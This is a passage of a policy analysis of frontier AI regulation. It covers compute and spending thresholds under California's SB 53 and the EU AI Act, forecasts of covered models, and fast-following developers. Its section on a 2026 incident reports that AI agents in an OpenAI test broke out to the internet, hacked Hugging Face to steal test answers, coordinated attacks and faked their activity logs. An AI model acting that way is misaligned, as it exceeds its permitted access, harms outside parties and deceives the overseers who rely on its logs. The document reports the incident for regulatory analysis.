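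California's legislature seems to value the same practical advantages. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell early on that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify the result. A compute test still lets developers tell early, but the counting problems have made it less simple, and the December disclosure suggests that outside verification is weak in practice. People who had studied the public evidence closely were wrong by enough to misclassify a model, and they learned this only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

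A first filter also has to err toward including models, because a dangerous model that it misses may never be examined, whereas reviewers can dismiss a harmless one after examining it. The threshold should therefore be low, such as the 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic now recommends for large developers, provided that crossing it leads only to an initial check that takes little effort.

The state laws lack the second stage in Heim and Koessler's design, at which an official examines the model and decides what its developer should do. The EU comes closer to that design, since the Commission can correct the compute test's result in either direction. The December disclosure is therefore stronger evidence against the American use of compute than against compute thresholds in general.

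### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the test to the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models counts, and it must aim at abilities comparable to or beyond typical human cognition. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

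They compare frontier AI developers with banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because drugs are slow to develop and do not change after they leave the factory. Banks change their products constantly, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, so much of the regulation applies to the bank itself. A frontier developer looks more like a bank because it updates its models, combines them with other software and uses them internally. Some of the dangers also do not come from any particular model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a hostile government build powerful systems of its own, hire someone who sabotages its security, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such failures.

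A spending test would also make some of the counting problems irrelevant. Regulators would not need to decide whether an updated model is a new model, or how much computing went into it. They could require the company to disclose major new capabilities in any of its systems at regular intervals. Anthropic would almost certainly fall under this rule even if every Claude model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. So would the hypothetical start-up that had no revenue but spent $2 billion on research.

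One objection to a spending test is that a developer could divide its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who assume that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that any such manoeuvre would be obvious among so few firms. That seems right for OpenAI or Google, but it would be less convincing if there were fifty plausible developers, some of them abroad with accounts that American officials could not inspect.

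Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to many developers well behind the frontier. If a manageable number of firms had such capabilities, a second company-based rule might cover them. If too many firms had them, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules because the most advanced systems would pose distinctive risks.

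A month before their paper appeared, a working group that advised California after the SB 1047 veto took a less favourable view of company-based tests. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that thresholds based on a developer's general properties can miss key players in AI. A young company may have few employees and little revenue while it trains a very capable model. A retailer or an oil company could meet almost any size test without doing frontier work. Among tests based on cost, the working group preferred training compute, although for most purposes it would combine compute with other measures.

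This warning applies more strongly to the revenue test that California later adopted than to the research-spending test Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Revenue measures how much a company sells, whereas AI research spending at least measures the activity that concerns the legislature. But spending is still an input, so a developer that finds a cheaper way to reach the frontier can fall below a spending threshold just as it can fall below a compute threshold. The spending test may stay useful for longer, because a company's research budget includes the many experiments that made an efficient final run possible. McCandlish, who thinks regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs, still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research.

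A law's coverage also depends on how it combines its tests. Under the state laws, the main duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. A law could instead cover any developer that passed either 10^26 operations or $1 billion of research spending. This could bring in efficient labs and start-ups without revenue, because a developer missed by one test might meet the other. It would also cover some companies that spend heavily on mediocre models, and it would still miss a developer that reached the frontier while staying below both thresholds.

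### The Hugging Face intrusion

A 2026 incident at OpenAI, one of the best-known developers in the world, tested the scope of California's law. During an internal test in June and July, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision) exploited a software flaw to reach the internet without permission. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

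SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules, but Snow may have meant a different threshold.

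Snow's "threshold" could refer to the seriousness of the incident or to the compute behind the model. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests that Snow meant seriousness.

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one from the theft or alteration of a model's weights and the other from a loss of control. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the intrusion caused no known harm on that scale. The faked logs might fall under the remaining kind, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

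The statute's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Mission Local describes it more broadly, saying that reportable incidents are those that happen outside an evaluation. A California State Assembly hearing paper cites an OpenAI statement whose title places this incident "during model evaluation", but OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. Unless it had also set out to provoke deception, the exception should not apply. Reporting would then depend on whether the agents' behaviour showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably disagree about that.

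This assumes that the agents ran on what the law counts as a frontier model. If OpenAI had trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations, nothing the agents did could have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, even if someone had died. McCandlish may be right that it did, but there is little evidence. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, and IT之家's account gives no basis for the statement, which may come from California's own review of the law. Neither Snow's reported remark nor the office's statement mentions the model's training compute. The officials' words therefore suggest that the intrusion was excluded because the definition of an incident is narrow, though the compute threshold could also have excluded it.

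This kind of intrusion is reportable only if California's law covers the model and its list of incidents includes the intrusion, so lowering the compute threshold or lengthening the list might not be enough on its own. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the state's review on 18 November, addresses both problems with recommendations for broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies.

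Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Its definition of a safety incident was broader, but it used a threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum training cost of $100 million. If McCandlish's explanation is correct, SB 1047 might not have covered the model either, unless the state had revised the threshold in time. A test based on research spending would have avoided this uncertainty, because it would have covered OpenAI whichever model the agents used. The legislature would still have had to define an incident in a way that included what the agents did.

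*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence on AI risks for future policy. In this case, the public evidence came from OpenAI and from outside investigators it chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

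## Forecasts of how many models and developers will cross the thresholds

A compute threshold that covers a handful of developers today could cover many more in a few years without any change to the law, because the largest training runs keep growing. The median forecast for the end of 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 81 above the American states' 10^26. The number of developers could be far lower.

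### How the forecast works

Kumar and Manning start by assuming that the world's total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates. The first comes from their historical data, in which total training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. The second is Romeo Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth, which combines a 2.25-fold increase in the computing power of the available chips with a 1.5-fold increase in the share of it used for AI. Kumar and Manning give the slower estimate three times as much weight (0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1) and admit that the weighting is subjective.

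Kumar and Manning estimate that training models for release takes up 40% of this computing in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users, research experiments and other work.

Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017–2023. In those years, the fraction of compute used by models no bigger than x times the size of the year's largest was roughly x^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, the top band, models within a factor of ten of the largest, gets 90% of the compute, and the next band, models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size, gets 9%. A program draws models at random from each band until the band's compute runs out, then counts how many exceed each threshold. They run the program 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

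| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The cumulative totals accelerate because the largest run keeps growing while the threshold stays fixed. When k is 1, each band gets a tenth of the compute of the band above it, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so every band holds about the same number of models. The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run therefore stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35. At 4.1-fold a year, the largest run grows tenfold in about 20 months, which puts another band of about 15 models a year above the threshold, so the annual number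 of new models above it rises by roughly nine each year. The medians in the table rise at a similar rate, from 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 to 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years.

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the counts observed in 2020–2023, all of which fell within their 90% ranges. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be.

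### The largest model share

To place the bands, Kumar and Manning derive the size of each year's biggest training run from the largest model share, which is that run's fraction of the year's training compute across all released models. In their data, GPT-3 accounted for about 46% of the compute in 2020, and Google's Minerva accounted for 15% in 2022.

The biggest run's share of the total also limits how many developers could train at that scale. If that share is s, then n runs of the same size use n × s, which cannot exceed 1, so n is at most 1/s. A share of 0.5 allows two developers, and 0.05 allows twenty.

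Both figures are upper bounds, because reaching them would use all of the year's training compute, leaving none for smaller models or for any developer to train a second model of that size. In the forecast's pattern with k at 1, only 90% of the compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run's share is 0.5, 40% of the year's compute is left for the rest of that band, which is too little for a second run of equal size. If its share is 0.05, the band can hold at most eighteen runs of that size, and fewer if some of the compute goes to mid-sized models.

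However, the bound limits only the number of developers that can match the largest run. If the largest run uses half of the compute, the other half could still supply ten runs a tenth as large, each by a different developer. A law with its threshold at a tenth of the largest run would then cover eleven developers. A high share is therefore evidence that one developer is far ahead on compute, but the law could still cover a fairly large number of developers.

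The forecast is very sensitive to this share. In a worked example, Kumar and Manning hold total compute fixed and get about 20 models across four bands when the share is 0.5, and 224 when it is 0.05. A lower share makes the models in every band smaller, so the same compute can train more of them.

Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the largest scale, and mentioned xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers. For 2025–2028 they therefore sampled the share from between 0.05 and 0.5, favouring lower values. When they treat all values in that range as equally likely, the medians for 2028 fall from 165 to 137 and from 81 to 68. Because they assumed some spreading of the frontier, citing their results as evidence of it would be circular.

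Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Others therefore use much of the world's AI compute, though presumably much of it goes to work other than developing frontier models.

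But the leaders seem to be growing faster than everyone else. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That rate is slightly higher than Dean's figure for chips but well below 4.1-fold, so the forecast depends on AI taking a rising share of those chips. If that share has stopped rising, the counts would climb more slowly, and the largest run would take about 29 months to grow tenfold, assuming it grows as fast as total capacity.

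### A second forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead with the largest training run. It projects investment in that run, hardware performance and the run's length, then estimates how many smaller models will accompany it. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and about 80 by 2028, compared with their 47. The two forecasts draw on the same database of notable models, so they are not independent.

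Epoch AI's forecast also includes a scenario in which investment levels off, only one or two developers keep spending at the top level, and just three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. In that scenario, 61 models still exceed 10^26 by 2030, compared with 235 in the median scenario. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models while very few developers remain at the frontier.

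### Counts so far

The most recent full public list seems to be Epoch AI's from mid-2025, which has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. This is about halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so the forecast was on course at that point. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports an average of about two new models a month during 2024. If that pace had continued, the total would be about 69 by the end of 2026, inside the forecast range of 51 to 119, though the real figure could be well above or below 69. The European Commission's official list should give a firmer count once it appears.

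Twelve developers trained the 33 models. OpenAI trained eight, Google six and Anthropic five, for a total of 19. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu trained two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco trained one each. Inflection stays on the list, although most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024, because the count is cumulative.

Small errors in the estimates could change the number of developers on the list. The models from Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are all estimated at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25, and if the true figures were 10% lower, the list would have nine developers. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

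Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24, and there seems to be no public list to compare it with. Sexton's list of seven frontier developers in May 2026 is not a substitute, because it doesn't show who has crossed a particular threshold.

### From models to covered developers

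The 33 models came from twelve developers, an average of 2.75 each. At the same ratio, 165 models in 2028 would come from 60 developers, but if the existing twelve trained all the new models, there would still be only twelve. Kumar and Manning's method cannot show which outcome is more likely, and Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work. That number matters more to New York, which registers companies, than to the EU, where duties apply to each model and 165 models would be a heavy load for regulators whoever made them.

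Some models in the forecast will never come under the rules. A company may release a model only in China, for example, or keep it out of Europe to avoid the AI Act. Kumar and Manning also doubt whether the Act treats video generators as general-purpose models, and three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) are video generators.

Other omissions make the forecast too low. It leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, although the EU's rules could apply to some of them. It also leaves out models that developers use only internally, which the state laws can cover.

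The database includes only notable models, for example those with over 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or training costs above $1 million. Almost any model near the frontier qualifies, but smaller ones are easy to miss. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that three models will exceed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then have used less than a thousandth of the compute of those leading models, and many models of that size may go unrecorded.

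Kumar and Manning try to correct for this by giving smaller models more of the compute, which raises their median forecast for 2028 to 221 models above 10^25 FLOP. However, their appendix gives the same figures for an unrelated test, in which training gets a larger share of all AI compute. One set is presumably a copying error, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

### If leading models need less compute

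These counts also depend on estimates of training compute, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that some estimates are too high. When a developer publishes few details, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A developer with better algorithms gets higher scores from the same compute, so this method will tend to overestimate the compute of the most efficient developers.

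The count above 10^26 is more likely to change. Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models on the mid-2025 list, but its place there now looks doubtful because Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that even the later Opus versions 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26. The count above 10^25 should change much less. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that several of them lie between 10^25 and 10^26.

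The disclosure also casts doubt on the assumption that 40% of AI compute trains released models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. Forty percent of that would be $4 billion, enough for about 57 runs of 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million each. Even if each run cost three times as much, $4 billion would pay for 19 in a single quarter. Unless Anthropic trained a few models far larger than the rest, most of the money must have gone to other uses, such as experiments and serving users. If other leading developers are similar, Kumar and Manning's forecast allocates too much compute to training, and their model counts are probably too high.

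The count could fall even as more developers become able to build capable models. Epoch AI's median scenario gives the largest run a share of about 0.2 of total training compute, so at most five developers could match that run. If a new method then achieved the same capability with a third of the compute, which is about the gain that Nesov attributes to the improvements of 2026, up to fifteen developers would have enough compute to reach that level. They would also need to learn the method or find one as good. Some or all of their models might be below the legal threshold. These developers would be matching the leader's old model, since the leader could use the same method in a larger run.

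## New developers and fast followers, and what holds them back

A fast follower is a developer that reaches a leader's capability level some months later, usually at lower cost. A frontier law that covers only a few companies could work for years if followers are scarce or far behind. If many developers follow closely, those companies will account for only part of the risk the law targets.

### How fast training gets cheaper

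Suppose efficiency gains cut the compute needed to reach a fixed capability by a factor of g each year. A capability that first took C FLOP then takes C / g^t FLOP after t years, and the compute needed falls tenfold in log 10 / log g years. If g is 6, that is 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A developer that matched a 10^26 FLOP model 15 months after its release would need only about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of the American one.

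The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. The paper assumes that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where k measures how much a developer gains from extra compute and b measures the quality of its algorithms. It estimates k at 0.168, the average from comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama, because the models in each family share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

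This estimate is rough because k is based on only twelve models. Using the Llama 2 family alone would give a fourfold gain, and using Llama 3.1 alone would give a twentyfold gain. The full range is from no gain to a 50-fold gain. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

Followers may do better than either figure, because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models and a follower can learn from a leader's outputs. A more direct method is to find the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score and measure how fast that minimum falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it fell roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the score levels.

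Those higher rates probably overstate algorithmic progress. Later developers can train with the tests in mind, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering. A single inefficient model can also distort the result. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, a bigger drop than a week of better algorithms could explain.

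| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed one year later to match a 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 9-fold | 13 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the threefold rate, an older estimate, alongside a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in computing per dollar. Combined with that hardware improvement, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability 7.8-fold a year, so a training run that cost $70 million would cost about $9 million a year later.

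Small developers may not get the full benefit of new algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique saves about 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Ho and colleagues assumed that the rate of algorithmic progress was the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

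The price of running a model can fall without rival models becoming cheaper to train, for example if a developer shrinks its model, buys better chips or accepts a lower profit. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, but that comparison does not cover what either company spent on training.

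### DeepSeek's surprise and what came after it

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. The lab reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million in rented chip time, not counting earlier research and experiments. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

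In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model built on its V3 model. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether frontier AI would need so many chips.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, helps show how unusual R1 was. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores and dates to show how many months passed between the first model in the data to score at least as high as each follower's model and the follower's model itself.

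| Follower's model | Released | Score | First model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (UAE) | September 2023 | 111.3 | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Mistral Medium 3 (France) | May 2025 | 134.9 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 months |
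| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | o3, April 2025 | 7–8 months |

The one-month figure understates R1's lag, because o1 scored three points higher. R1 fell between OpenAI's September preview and its full December release. The other entries are also imprecise. The best score on the index rose by about 12 points in the eleven months after o1, so an error of three points, which is well within Epoch AI's margins, would change the estimated lag by nearly three months.

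By the end of 2025, however, DeepSeek's lag had grown from one month back to seven or eight, while Alibaba and Moonshot now had models within a point of DeepSeek's. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it judged the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time, though still behind the American leaders. It also saw a growing number of Chinese companies at their country's frontier.

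### The lag in 2026

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train towards a public test but not one they have never seen. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

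Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, came closer in June with its open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Other estimates are lower still. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the figure at around 3% by October.

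Percentages like these are hard to interpret, because nearly every strong model now gets close to full marks on the easier tests. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on the competition problems, less than a point below Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench it scored 42%, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview. An average that includes many easy tests will show a small gap even if the harder tests show a large one.

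Dangerous capabilities matter more for a frontier law than average performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, using short tasks to test particular hacking skills and simulated computer networks to test whether a model could carry out a long attack unaided. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk during the year.

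A result that came within days seems to point the other way. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and British and American officials tested it together for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

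The two findings are compatible because leading models have improved so quickly at hacking that a short delay can mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in cybersecurity by CAISI's measure, but it solved 39% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. These comparisons use only models that testers could obtain, so the real lag is longer if a leading lab has a stronger model that it uses only internally.

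### What a short lag costs

The efficiency rate also gives a rough idea of how much compute a follower needs. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer eight months behind needs about 30% of the compute the leader used, and one four months behind needs about 55%. A developer with only a tenth of the compute would be 15 months behind if better algorithms were its only advantage. So developers that stay within four to eight months of the leader must either have substantial compute or be getting outside help.

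Some of that help comes from the leaders themselves. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built with domestic chips, staff and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. They ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. The division matters for a register because a follower that depends on the leaders may fall behind if they cut it off.

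Measures against distillation may already be slowing followers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like models three or four times its size. Scarcity slows followers down but also gives them a reason to find more efficient designs.

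CAISI puts Z.ai's market value in July 2026 at $65 billion, but its 2025 revenue at only $105 million. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would reach $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Z.ai would then first count as a large frontier developer under the American laws in January 2029, however much compute it used before that.

### Start-ups and state programmes

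Several American start-ups also have far more money than revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, reached a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without a product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that summer. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October to build open-weight frontier models.

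At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million each, $2 billion would pay for 28 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or nine if each cost three times as much. A start-up with that much money could meet the legal definition of a frontier developer fairly easily, but keeping up with the leaders would be much harder. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $2 billion every two weeks.

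A large investment in a company does not show that it is training frontier models. For example, Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, let customers fine-tune open-weight models that other companies had trained.

State-backed developers have mostly trained smaller models, often to serve their own languages or reduce their dependence on foreign companies. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B, which was about 18 months behind the leaders. In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That implies about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, below every threshold discussed so far.

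In April 2025 the Indian government chose a start-up called Sarvam to build a national model and promised it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. If Sarvam ran all of them for the full six months at 40% of their rated speed to train a single model, it would use about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold but only a quarter of the American one. Mistral, a private French company, has probably come closest to the frontier of any developer outside the United States and China, but it was still about eight months behind in May 2025.

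Other governments are mainly paying for data centres. Under the Stargate UAE plan of 2025, the Emirati company G42 is to build a very large site in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The project makes the Emirates an important host, but G42 does not become a frontier developer through it. The EU's planned "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each, would also provide computing for other organisations.

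A company can also be both a developer and a host. xAI trains its own Grok models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Counting owners of large data centres as frontier developers would include companies that train no models and miss developers that use rented data centres.

### What keeps the frontier concentrated

Matching an existing model's capabilities becomes cheaper over time, while building a frontier model becomes more expensive. In an earlier forecast, the think tank CNAS expected both trends, with rising costs producing an oligopoly at the frontier and capabilities spreading quickly behind it. By its figures, the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. This makes it easier for followers to reach a level the leaders have already passed, but not to fund a model at the new frontier.

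Capital is the most obvious barrier, and success makes it easier to raise. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI can spend such revenue on more computing power, and most followers cannot match that spending. State support partly offsets this disadvantage for Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that state policy and capital back their strategy of releasing open-weight models, though its report also argues for American countermeasures.

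State money does not solve the shortage of chips. Chinese companies have got around American export controls partly by renting advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for access to large amounts of such computing. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, a close follower, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely.

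The largest sites are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. xAI aims to expand its Colossus 2 site to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100 chips, nearly as much as OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

Money and chips may still not be enough to reach the frontier. Meta is the best example. At the end of 2025 it owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing, more than OpenAI rented, and it had offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up. Meta used much of its hardware to select posts and advertisements, so comparing its total with OpenAI's overstates what it had for developing models. But if a company that rich can struggle to reach the frontier, experienced staff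 and unpublished methods must matter a good deal.

Those methods may be a growing part of the leaders' advantage, since McCandlish credits more efficient training with much of the recent gain in capability. backslashN worries that unmonitored computing may therefore soon be enough to train dangerous models, or may be already. That would happen quickly if the methods leaked or others rediscovered them. While the methods stay private, they widen the lead of the company that has them.

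### The compute outside the leading labs

OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the total and keep growing a third faster than it does. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five.

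At the end of 2025 the world had the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s in operation. At least 8 million of them were probably outside the five best-equipped labs, doing work such as recommending videos, serving cloud customers and running open-weight models. A 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 33,000 H100s, or 0.4% of those 8 million, for three months at 40% of their rated speed.

Most of those chips are already in use, and a training run needs thousands of them connected in one place. Still, there is enough hardware outside the leading labs for many more developers to cross the legal thresholds, if they can pay for it. Reaching the frontier would be much harder, because it also takes years of experiments and people who know what to try.

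Once the leaders use most of the world's AI computing, their use can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If the leaders slowed then, followers would have a better chance of catching up through cheaper training, provided enough computing was left for them.

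## Distillation and open-weight release

A follower can also learn directly from a leader's model, by distilling it or by using its published weights. Both routes spread capability to organisations that the definitions and registers do not cover.

### How distillation works

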